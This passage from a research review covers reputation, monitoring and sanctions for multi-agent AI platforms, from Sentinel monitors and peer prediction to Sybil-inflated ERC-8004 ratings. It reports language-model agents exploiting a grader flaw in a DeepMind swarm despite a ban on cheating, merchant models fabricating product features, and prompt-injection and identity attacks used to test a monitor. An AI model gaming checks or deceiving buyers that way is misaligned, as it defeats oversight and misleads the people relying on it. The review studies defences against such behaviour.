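| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Naive did worse than random removal on all three platforms against agents told to abuse it. Backfire did best against these agents, because an agent that lies constantly soon files a report that the verifier rejects. But Backfire scored only 0.72 against the subtler bad agents on the chatbot platform. Good agents there sometimes filed mistaken reports, and the verifier sometimes rejected correct ones. In both cases the platform removed the accuser.

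EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of platform and bad agent, including those not in the table. It gives less weight to an agent's later reports after a false one, but never removes the agent for it. It removes a violator when other agents report it. This can take longer than Backfire, but it spares honest agents that make mistakes. On the advertising platform, with agents told only to win at all costs, EscRepVote and Backfire removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice as many compliant agents. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations.

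Small differences between the scores mean little. In a separate test with the same settings but four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 on the advertising platform with the trained bad agents, against 2.76 in the main experiment. Variation of this size is too small to explain the collapse of Naive under abuse or the uneven record of Backfire.

A bigger concern is how EscRepVote would work beyond 15 rounds, because its penalties never expire and also apply to honest mistakes. If the verifier rejects 5% of a careful agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports, just above the level at which it can trigger a check alone. After 120 reports, its reputation is 0.64 and it can no longer do so. On a platform that ran for years, the most active honest reporters would lose their influence. The platform could let old penalties expire, but then a liar could also recover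 its reputation by waiting.

The simulated platforms also admitted no newcomers after a run began. On an open platform, an accuser whose reputation had fallen to 0.21 could return under a new identity with a reputation of 2/3, and a party could use many Sybil identities to accuse the same rival. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a skilled attacker might also try to deceive the verifier. This seems a serious risk with a verifier as small as theirs.

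### Sentinels and a coordinator

An alternative is to assign monitoring to agents that do not compete with anyone. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, September 2025) proposes an architecture with two kinds of security agent. Sentinel Agents read the messages that other agents exchange and send alerts to a Coordinator Agent, which sets the security policy, decides how to respond, and can isolate an offender or revoke its access.

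The operator can place a Sentinel beside a single agent or route all traffic through one Sentinel. In either position, the Sentinel can stop a harmful message before it arrives. The operator can also have a Sentinel monitor the whole conversation, which gives it the widest view, but it can then only flag a harmful message after it arrives.

Gosmar and Dahl also considered building these defences into every agent instead. Agents on an open system come from many developers, who would each have to build the same protections and would do so inconsistently. The extra work would also slow the agents down. Their main objection is that an individual agent sees only its own part of the traffic, so it cannot easily notice several others colluding. With separate Sentinels, the Coordinator can update the policy for everyone at once, and the ordinary agents can focus on their tasks. A Sentinel also has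 no sales to gain by accusing an honest agent, although its operator might. Like the Gateway in Reay's posse, the Coordinator is a single point of failure, since whoever captured it could isolate any agent.

Gosmar and Dahl had not fully implemented the design when they first published it. They tested a prototype with 162 synthetic attacks in a simulated travel-planning conversation and reported that it detected them. A revised version of the paper describes a harder test, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The attacks included attempts to extract data, false claims of identity, invented facts and prompt injection (text planted in a message to make the receiving agent follow an attacker's instructions). Many of the harmless messages were deliberately confusing, such as warnings that quoted an attack.

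With Gemma 4 12B, a model small enough for a laptop, the Sentinel caught 419 of the 500 attacks and flagged 57 harmless messages. It caught all 180 easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. Simple text-matching rules caught 130 attacks on their own. Adding them to Gemma caught no further attacks and raised 27 more false alarms. The Sentinel flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks but identified only eight as identity attacks, so a Coordinator would often not know whether to cancel a stolen credential or isolate the sender.

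The test did not cover collusion, the main reason for having a separate watcher. Nearly all the messages stood alone, and the test measured only whether the Sentinel flagged them, not what a Coordinator then did. In a smaller test on longer conversations, a check for suspicious patterns of behaviour flagged 40 of 50 hostile conversations and 25 of 50 harmless ones. The false alarms included every conversation in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The Sentinel also had to judge factual claims from its model's own knowledge, which might expose a false statement about geography but not a seller's false claim to have checked 500 suppliers' addresses. It took more than nine seconds per message on the laptop, which was too slow to hold back messages in a live conversation.

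Rare attacks would make false alarms a bigger problem, just as rare dishonesty does for an enforcer that removes agents. If 1% of messages were attacks and the Sentinel performed as it did in the test, about 93% of its alarms would be false. Ordinary messages are probably easier to judge than the tricky ones in the test, but even if the Sentinel flagged only 1% of harmless messages, more than half of its alarms would be false. The Coordinator helps if it waits for more evidence before it isolates anyone.

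### A swarm with no sheriff

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro as they worked on 71 mathematical problems. The agents could see cheating, but nobody could punish it. Clark sets out the main findings in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

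The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. An automatic grader checked each proof, and every proof it accepted went into the library for the others to study. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit.

The agents solved 37 problems properly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off worthless proofs as real ones. Other agents found these proofs in the library and learned the method from them. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

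Clark reports that 9% of the agents used the flaw and another 5% refused at first, then joined in. Another 24% refused and objected, while 62% never noticed the flaw because the problems disappeared so quickly. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 24 objected and 14 cheated. These figures describe one run, but according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

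The agents that changed their minds explained why in their written reasoning. Some had seen false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The competition also put honest agents at a disadvantage, because each problem went permanently to whoever submitted first. An agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof and then lose the problem to a cheat that had done almost no work. After this happened several times, some agents gave up on genuine proofs. These explanations are plausible, but a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what caused its behaviour.

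The agents that objected to the cheating audited the library, warned others on the message board, proposed repairs to the grader and asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheats. One announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the competition. Some of the agents that had joined the cheating also reported the flaw. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it or penalise its author. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that such swarms need ways to settle disputes and sanctions that increase with repeated offences.

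Google DeepMind set up every agent in this swarm, which was closed to outsiders, and all the agents ran on the same model under the same ban on cheating. The study is therefore evidence about how honesty erodes among agents already inside a system, but it cannot show how a platform should decide which agents to admit. It also shows that having a single owner is not enough to keep agents honest if they compete for credit.

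### Wrongful bans, missed violations and visible punishment

The deterrence condition, p(S + V) > G, takes for granted that honest agents go unpunished. If the platform also punishes an honest agent with probability q, then cheating raises the risk of punishment only from q to p, and the condition becomes

(p − q)(S + V) > G.

In the earlier example, an even chance of losing 210 was just enough to deter an agent from cheating for a gain of 100. If honest agents have a 10% chance of losing the same amount, the extra loss from cheating is only 0.4 × 210 = 84, which is less than the gain, so the penalty no longer deters cheating. On the advertising and chatbot platforms that Ye and Steinhardt ran with the Naive rule, p and q were nearly equal for the trained agents, so even a very large penalty would give an agent almost no reason to be honest.

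Catching more cheats helps only if it doesn't lead to too many false accusations. Gosmar and Dahl tested this by making their Sentinel quicker to raise an alarm and trying it on 267 attacks and 244 harmless messages. With the cautious model Qwen3 8B, the Sentinel caught 184 attacks instead of 106, while its false alarms rose only from four to ten. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate grew from about 0.38 to 0.65. With Gemma, it caught 12 more attacks but raised ten more false alarms, and the gap stayed at about 0.75. These rates are for messages rather than agents, so they are only a rough guide to p and q.

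Punishment can also deter agents only if they know about it, and Ye and Steinhardt's results provide little evidence about such deterrence. Their agents could see who had been banned, but not who had reported them or whose reports the verifier had upheld. The shared instructions on reporting included a warning that a report could get its target banned, but did not mention any penalty for a false report. The better versions probably worked by removing bad agents or discounting their reports, rather than by persuading them to stop.

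In the DeepMind swarm, seeing others go unpunished seems to have encouraged cheating, since some agents joined in afterward. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested the effect of punishment more directly. She gave agents software to repair and a test that no correct repair could pass, and forbade them to edit the test. Some agents learned that another agent had edited it without penalty, and others learned that the edit had been blocked and reversed as a violation. Across three recent models and 104 runs, no agent edited the test in either case. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, reported the problem to a human more often after learning of a punishment (four of seven runs, compared with two of seven), but only under one version of the instructions.

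Neither group cheated, so the experiment could not show whether punishment reduces cheating. Most runs also included an instruction not to treat an unpunished violation as permission. The agents read about only one offence, whereas those in the swarm watched cheats take one problem after another. Zhang's single-agent runs on these tasks did produce three forbidden edits, each after a message falsely claimed that the agent's principal had authorised the change.

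## Paying agents to report honestly about one another

A reputation record is only as accurate as the reports behind it, and storing ratings in a registry such as ERC-8004 doesn't make them true. In Ye and Steinhardt's work, a verifier could check an accusation against the accused agent's recent actions. Most reports about a deal are harder to check, because only the buyer and the seller know how it went.

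Reporters also have reasons to lie or keep quiet. *An Incentive Compatible Reputation Mechanism* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) lists several. Any report helps the reporter's competitors. A good report makes the reporter look worse by comparison and may send more customers to a seller whose time is already scarce. A false bad report has the opposite effects. The paper proposes paying agents for their reports, under a rule that makes the truth worth more than a lie as long as most other agents are honest.

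### Brokers that buy and sell reports

In their model, agents meet in random pairs and play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats. Separate broker agents trade in reports and take no part in the game. A deal has four steps:

1. Each agent picks a broker and pays it for the other agent's record, a list of the most recent reports.
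2. Each agent decides whether to go ahead. If both agree, each hands the other two signed updates to its own record, one good and one bad.
3. They play, and each sees whether the other cooperated or cheated.
4. Each sends either the good or the bad update to its broker. The broker pays for it only if it matches the next report about the same agent.

The signed updates stop strangers from changing the record of an agent they never dealt with. The broker compares each report with the next one because a reporter could copy an earlier one. Agents pay to look each other up in a separate currency that they can't exchange for their winnings, and the brokers set prices to break even. An agent whose reports rarely match runs out of this currency and can no longer look anyone up.

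The rule works only if a seller's conduct in one deal helps predict its conduct in the next. Suppose a seller delivers 90% of the time, regardless of what it did before, and the buyer knows this. Even after a failed delivery, the buyer can expect to earn more by reporting success, because the next report will probably be good. Jurca and Faltings prove that no payment based on later reports can make honesty pay in this case.

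When everyone else reports honestly, an agent does best to report honestly too if the seller is more likely than not to repeat its last action, whether that was cooperating or cheating. Jurca and Faltings argue that honesty is also best when the agent knows nothing about the seller's habits, because a seller that cooperates with a fixed probability p does the same thing twice in a row with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. But that probability is an average over good and bad reports. If p is 0.9, a good report matches the next one 90% of the time and a bad report only 10%. The argument therefore fails once buyers learn what the seller is like, which is what the brokers exist to tell them.

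In a simplified example, a seller repeats its last behaviour with probability 0.8, and a matching report earns 1. If everyone else is honest, the truth earns 0.8 on average and a lie earns 0.2. If a share q of the others lie, the truth earns 0.8 − 0.6q and a lie earns 0.2 + 0.6q. With 20% liars, the truth earns 0.68 and a lie 0.32. The two earn the same at q = 0.5, and above that lying earns more. Jurca and Faltings find the same limit in their own model, where false reports must stay below half of the total.

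The example leaves out any outside gain from lying. If a false bad report would bring the reporter business worth 10 from a rival, the payment for a match has to be about 17 when everyone else is honest, and about 28 when 20% of the others lie. Jurca and Faltings's currency buys only access to records, so it cannot outweigh a gain worth more than that access.

They tested the scheme in a simulation with 5,000 trading agents, each of which played about 1,000 games, and ten brokers. Using the records prevented about 40% of the deals in which somebody would have cheated. They then made 10% of the agents lie in every report and another 10% lie half the time, so about 15% of reports were false. Both groups of liars eventually ran out of reputation money. They chose in advance which agents would lie, so the simulation shows that liars lose money but not that self-interested agents would learn to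 be honest.

A companion paper by Jurca and Faltings, *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management*, examines what happens as lying spreads. It simulated 10,000 agents that traded only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5. The liars all followed one of three strategies: reporting the opposite of what they saw, always giving bad reports, or reporting at random. The table applies the paper's formulas to a seller that cooperates 90% of the time and a cheat that cooperates 20% of the time. Each cell gives the seller's recorded reputation, then the cheat's.

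| What the liars report | 30% liars | 50% liars |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite | 0.66 and 0.38 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Always bad | 0.63 and 0.14 | 0.45 and 0.10 |
| At random | 0.78 and 0.29 | 0.70 and 0.35 |

Liars who report the opposite of what happened do the most damage to the ranking. When they make up 50% of reporters, the record is useless, and beyond that the cheat looks better than the good seller. Liars who condemn everyone leave the ranking intact, but at 50% they push the good seller below the threshold, so nobody trades with it.

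### Agreeing on a lie

A rule that pays agents when their reports agree also pays them when those reports are false. Jurca and Faltings admitted in 2003 that two colluding agents could defeat their scheme, because one could invent reports to raise the other's reputation.

In what economists call peer prediction, people are paid according to how their reports compare with other people's. Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, illustrate it with a plumber. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that her plumber is good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their clients and bad ones 15%. If he does good work for her, she expects another client to be satisfied with probability 0.87, and if he does bad work, with probability 0.39. The platform pays her only if her report matches another client's, $1.54 for a positive report and $2.62 for a negative one. Telling the truth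 therefore earns her $1 more on average than lying, whether the work was good ($1.34 against $0.34) or bad ($1.60 against $0.60).

Before the job, an honest client can expect about $1.40 for her report. If all the clients agreed to condemn every plumber, each would earn $2.62 every time, and if they agreed to praise every plumber, each would earn $1.54. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that in every scheme of this kind that compares a good-or-bad report with just one other, at least one way of lying together pays more than honesty.

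Jurca and Faltings compare each report with at least four others and pay more when it matches all but one of them than when it matches all of them. Even a good plumber sometimes fails, so complete agreement is suspicious. The right payments are hard to work out by hand, so a program searches for them. The scheme can withstand some groups of colluders, but Jurca and Faltings say that no scheme can work if one party controls all the identities. On an open platform, a party may need only enough identities to write most of the reports on one little-known seller to defeat the scheme there.

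*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of this field, describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues recruited people online to play a simple peer-prediction game many times. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than the truth. A second group, which received a fixed payment whatever it reported, was more honest. The review cautions that a fixed payment gives people no reason to do work that takes effort, whereas these players only had to pass on a signal they had been given. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that the experimenters told the players what each outcome paid but, unlike a real surveyor, never suggested honesty as a strategy.

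Later schemes remove some of the profitable lies, but *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that reporters may still coordinate on a signal other than the one the platform wants. For instance, buyers might all rate a seller by its price, and so agree with one another without judging its work. Researchers have also begun to apply peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps to predict another model's answer, and claims that this resists deception even when the supervisor is weaker than the models.

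### Giving less weight to bad witnesses

In Yu and Singh's *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003), each agent learns from its own dealings which witnesses to believe, and agents receive no payment for testimony.

An agent that wants to know about a stranger asks its neighbours, who either answer from direct experience or refer it to someone else. Every witness starts with a weight of 1. Once the agent has dealt with the stranger itself, it compares the outcome with each witness's testimony and multiplies that witness's weight by

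1 − ½ × |testimony − outcome|,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A witness that rated a seller at 0.9 when the outcome was 0.1 keeps 60% of its weight. After three such errors it has about 22% left. The agent treats the lost weight as uncertainty, so testimony from a known liar counts as knowing nothing rather than as evidence of the opposite.

Yu and Singh simulated 100 agents. Ten reported the opposite of their true ratings, ten exaggerated upward, ten exaggerated downward, and the other 70 were honest. The average prediction error started at about 0.31, then fell to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds and below 0.05 after 8,000. The weight given to witnesses that reported the opposite dropped to about 0.2, while the weight given to honest witnesses hardly changed. Learning which witnesses to believe reduced the error far more than asking more of them, since going from one witness to six reduced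 it only from 20% to 17%.

The method needs no majority of honest witnesses, because each agent uses its own experience as the standard. But learning is slow. Only one agent asks a question in each round, so 8,000 rounds is about 80 questions per agent. A buyer that deals with strangers once or twice never asks that many, and a liar that returns under a new identity starts again with a weight of 1. The formula can also only lower a weight, and an honest witness that is off by 0.1 every time loses half its influence after 14 comparisons. Jurca and Faltings raised a more basic objection to an earlier version: it gave agents no reason to testify at all.

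*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) revives a similar idea for language model agents. Each agent keeps separate ratings for how well another agent works and how far to trust its reports, and gradually isolates agents that report dishonestly. Separate ratings make sense because an agent that programs well may still lie about its competitors.

### Paying agents to monitor the rules

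*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, by Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), extends payment for agreement to agents that look for broken rules. They have in mind communities such as Wikipedia, where it is often a matter of judgement whether an edit breaks the rules.

When an agent submits something, the system picks a committee at random from agents that have volunteered. Each member votes on whether the submission is acceptable, and the majority decides. Payments are in tokens, which agents need to make their own submissions. A member that votes against the majority pays one token to the submitter. A member that joins the majority in accepting a submission gets nothing, and one that joins the majority in rejecting it receives a larger payment from the submitter.

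The larger payment makes checking worthwhile. Suppose 10% of submissions are bad and the other members never make mistakes. A correct rejection then pays nine tokens. A member that always votes to accept loses one token 10% of the time, or 0.1 on average. One that always votes to reject earns nine tokens 10% of the time and loses one the other 90%, so it breaks even. A member that checks earns 0.9 on average. When the others sometimes make mistakes, the formula lowers the payment slightly so that rejecting everything loses tokens.

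If each member errs 10% of the time, a committee of ten approves fewer than one in 2,000 bad submissions. Starting with five members and adding five more only when fewer than four agree saves effort, bringing the average number of members below 5.5, but is slightly less accurate. The scheme also discourages deliberate violations. If agents judge their own submissions correctly 95% of the time and the committee errs once in 2,000 times, an agent would have to value a bad submission about 19 times as much as a good one before it was worth trying.

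With ten conspirators among 500 volunteers, fewer than 1.5% of ten-member committees would include two or more of them, so a small conspiracy has little chance of succeeding. That protection disappears if one party can register as many volunteers as it likes. A party with 250 of the 500 identities would hold a majority on about 38% of committees.

Alechina and colleagues did not test this mathematical model on real or simulated agents. They acknowledge that voting to accept everything and voting to reject everything are also equilibria, but they expect honest checking to prevail because most members want the rules upheld. That expectation is reasonable for Wikipedia but less so for a marketplace, where the volunteers may be the submitter's competitors.

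### When every report is true

Honest reporting does not by itself make sellers honest. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tried to beat five reputation systems under the best possible conditions, in which every buyer told the truth and could hear from every other buyer.

Their simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half the time and 250 that cheated strategically. Buyers learned the result of each purchase after 14 days. The strategic sellers exploited this delay, built a good reputation on small sales before cheating on large ones, or replaced identities that had gained a bad reputation. The table gives the average cheat's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's in the second half of each 1,000-day run. The last column is for sellers that combined these methods.

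| System | Basis for trust | Random cheats | Strategic cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | The buyer's own experience | 122% | 6,765% |
| Beta | All buyers' reports | 63% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | Own experience, then reports weighted by the reporter's accuracy | 58% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | Own experience, then referred witnesses | 82% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | Units of trust that a seller must hold to make a sale | 0% | 578% |

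Four of the five systems made random cheating less profitable than honesty, and designers usually tested against random cheats. None of the five coped with the strategic sellers, not even Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen had designed themselves. The strategic sellers did not know which system they faced, and Kerr and Cohen had not tried to tune the sellers' methods.

TRAVOS did worse than Beta even though its buyers were more careful about whom to believe. Kerr and Cohen suggest that these buyers were slow to accept true warnings because they trusted a reporter only after it had proved accurate. Once they had enough experience of a seller, they also stopped listening to others, so they had to discover for themselves that the seller had changed.

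Two-thirds of the sellers in this market were dishonest, and sellers could create new identities for free. V in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero for any seller willing to start again, however accurate the reports. Another problem was that sellers who kept a good reputation on small sales and cheated on large ones earned more than honest sellers under four of the five systems. Under the fifth, Basic Trunits, they made only 35% of an honest seller's profit, because it scales each gain or loss of trust to the value of the sale.

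### A penalty based on complaints

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested reputation on language-model merchants. In their simulated market, each merchant wrote listings for real products from catalogues with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. The merchant saw only some of a product's true features and could add others to attract buyers. An added feature counted as a fabrication if the full catalogue entry did not support it.

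The four models tested were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Merchants told to be honest but also pressured to beat competitors still fabricated 63% to 80% of the time. Rewording the instruction seldom helped much, except when it warned that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. In one version of the test, that warning brought GPT-4.1-mini down to 48% and Gemini-2.5-Flash to 43%, but left Gemma at 81% and Llama at 72%. When language models acted as buyers, they usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one for the same product.

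The simulated platform never sees the catalogue entries. It sees only the rate of complaints, D, which includes mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers. A merchant's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1 and appears as a rating of up to five stars. It recovers a little each round, and the platform subtracts a penalty of

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives, c sets the general severity of the penalty, and λ makes the penalty heavier for merchants with a better reputation. Buyers scrutinise a trusted merchant less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints.

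In the experiments, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. An honest merchant with complaints from 5% of its buyers loses nothing. If c is 1, a value chosen here for illustration, a merchant with a perfect reputation and a complaint rate of 17.5% loses 0.46, or 2.3 stars. A merchant with the same complaint rate but a reputation of 0.2 loses 0.17, or less than one star.

To set τ, the platform looks at complaint rates across all its merchants. It assumes that those with the fewest complaints are honest, takes their rate as the level of mistaken complaints and adds a margin. This works while nearly honest merchants are the largest group. Yang and colleagues' merchants fabricated most of the time before any penalty, so a platform full of them might set τ too high. A platform that expects many liars can use a lower cut-off, but it has to know to do so. It also has to assume a value for λ, because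 it cannot tell from complaints alone how many misled buyers kept quiet. The scheme therefore requires some knowledge of how buyers behave, though no facts about individual products.

The forgiven margin protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales under this penalty. They kept 89% when the platform forgave nothing and 96% under three established methods, including the Beta system that Kerr and Cohen tested. The penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models, in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds.

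The penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants lied. Fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues added a short note to a merchant's instructions after its reputation dropped. Without mentioning honesty, they told the merchant that its reputation and sales had fallen after its last change and that it should reverse that change. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect, with or without the penalty.

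When the lesson stayed in view for the rest of the six-round run, the note and penalty together cut the fabrication rate by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, Gemma and Llama, to 16% and 20%. The rate fell by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the reminder, merchants began fabricating again once their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest, because they lied less only when lying lost them sales. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that fabrication fell. The note contained a direct order to undo the last change, and the merchants may just have obeyed it. When the researchers showed a note in every round, merchants became more honest even where lying didn't lose them sales. The deterrence condition assumes that an agent connects its losses with its lies, which these merchants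 mostly failed to do without the note.

That is a serious limit for an open platform. The operator can set the penalty, but the note goes into the merchant's instructions, which its owner controls. An owner that wants long-run sales might add such a note, but one that profits from quick fraud would not.

The researchers also told merchants to lie as much as they could without exceeding the complaint rate that the penalty forgives. The models misjudged this limit and lost reputation, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated perfectly would stay below the limit and mislead only about 2%. That figure rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints become four times as common, and the penalty does not work at all if complaints about liars are no more frequent than mistaken ones.

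Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants and live deployment for later work. In their study, a formula generated the complaints, so rivals could not file false ones against an honest merchant. A competitor that could push a merchant's complaint rate above 7.5% could trigger the penalty against that merchant, and would do the most harm to merchants with the best reputations.

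## ERC-8004, an open reputation registry in use

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for a public register of AI agents and the ratings they receive. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis set out the first version in *ERC-8004* (August 2025). They wanted agents from different organisations to be able to find one another and decide whom to trust, even if they had never dealt with each other before. The register has been running since January 2026. Anyone can add an agent, and almost anyone can rate the agents listed.

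ERC-8004 keeps ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Most online marketplaces keep theirs in a database that one company controls. Anyone can read the ledger or pay a small fee to add to it, but nobody can quietly delete or change an old entry. People and agents write to it from wallets, which are accounts that open with a secret key. People can create a wallet without giving a real name, and one person can create thousands. The ledger also holds small programs, called contracts, that apply fixed rules to whatever people submit. ERC-8004 was written for the Ethereum blockchain, but its contracts also run on others with lower fees, including BNB Smart Chain and Base.

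A false rating is therefore as permanent as an honest one. A blockchain can't verify whether a record is true, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of the field.

### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and stores a link to its registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description and a list of its services, with the endpoint (internet address) where other agents can reach each one. Only the owner and people the owner has authorised can change the link. The number is also a token that the owner can sell. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, Singh (2026) warns that the agent's reputation transfers with the token, so a new owner may have a clean record they did not earn.

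The Reputation Registry stores feedback on agents. Each entry has a value, up to two labels for what the value measures (such as "quality" or "uptime"), and sometimes a link to a longer report. Any wallet can rate an agent, except its owner and authorised operators. Reviewers can withdraw their ratings, which stay visible but are marked as withdrawn, and anyone can reply to a rating. The registry returns the average for whichever reviewers and labels the reader selects, and has no official score for an agent.

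The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and points it to a particular job, and only that validator can post the result, a number from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, rely on hardware that proves which program ran, or check a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output. The designers meant users to choose the method according to the task's risk, and their examples of tasks range from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis.

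The rules on who may leave a rating have changed since 2025. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task gave its client permission to review it. A later revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The contracts now in use have neither. Without the permission, a dishonest agent can't prevent reviews by refusing to authorise its customers, but strangers can also rate it. The permission would not have kept out Sybil identities, because an agent's owner could have authorised their own.

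### From registration to a first rating

Suppose a small firm builds an agent that checks suppliers' addresses.

1. The firm pays a fee to register the agent on Base. The Identity Registry gives it a number and records the link to its file.
2. In the file, the firm describes the service, says how other agents can contact it and lists the kinds of trust evidence it supports. The firm also names a wallet for payments.
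3. A buyer's agent searches for address checking, reads the file and asks the Reputation Registry for ratings. It finds none, so it decides to risk only a small job.
4. The two agents agree on the job by message. The buyer's agent pays through x402, a system for small automatic payments over the web.
5. When the results arrive, the buyer's agent posts a rating of 92 with the label "quality", and links to a report that cites the payment.

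The next buyer sees an average of 92 from one reviewer. It can look up the payment on the blockchain, but the payment doesn't show whether the addresses were right. The buyer also can't easily tell whether the reviewer was a customer or a second wallet belonging to the firm.

### Registrations without agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised, examines how people use ERC-8004. It is separate from Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains from the launch of each registry to 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, fees and x402 payments. The data include 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

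| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
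| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |

The paper's abstract describes the 3%, 4% and 15% as agents with a "live" service endpoint, but its introduction and main analysis call the endpoints "declared". "Declared" fits the method, because the researchers counted an agent if they could download a valid file that listed a service, whether or not the service worked. The share of agents that a buyer could hire is therefore probably lower.

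Most of the other registrations look like placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the agents there. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but many of the files were copies. The same sentence about an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent" described 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain.

An empty registration can have an honest explanation. Someone may reserve an identity before building the agent, as people do with web addresses, and some platforms register identities for their users. One account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate wallets. Still, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are offering services.

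### Why the scores cannot be trusted

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average score must meet before a stranger can rely on it, and the registry met none of them.

An average makes sense only if all the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 leaves the meaning of a value to whoever posts it, so that developers can record ratings, response times or income in the same place. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of these carried the label "revenues". On Ethereum, some reviewers using the label "review" gave marks out of 5 and others out of 100. Averaging a 4 out of 5 with an 86 out of 100 gives 45, which represents neither reviewer's opinion. The standard lets readers select a single label, but this doesn't separate the scales when both reviewers used the same label.

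Reviewers on BNB Smart Chain often rated personality and knowledge, while many of the labels on Base concerned financial risk. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents that claimed to be on both chains and had ratings on each. The agents' scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but nearly all of them scored above 90 on BNB Smart Chain, which left little variation to compare.

A trustworthy score also has to withstand a few hostile ratings. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a new rating v changes the average to

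(nm + v) / (n + 1).

The contracts accept ratings of up to 10^38, positive or negative, so one extreme rating can outweigh any realistic number of honest ones. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that a few false ones would still be enough. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to reach 90, and an agent with a single 80 needs only one. Xiong and colleagues found that, even with this limit, one rating of 100 would lift the median rated agent to 90 on each of the three chains. The registry doesn't limit repeat ratings either. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

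Ratings should also come from real dealings, but the contracts don't require evidence of them. Between 95% and 100% of the feedback, depending on the chain, cited neither a payment nor a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers searched the payment records on Base. They found that 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment x402 uses, and these reviewers had written 94.9% of the feedback.

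That doesn't prove the ratings false. A reviewer may have paid from another wallet or in another currency, and a service that only tests whether agents respond has nothing to pay for. A stronger sign of trouble is that 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not have learned from the register what they did or how to reach them.

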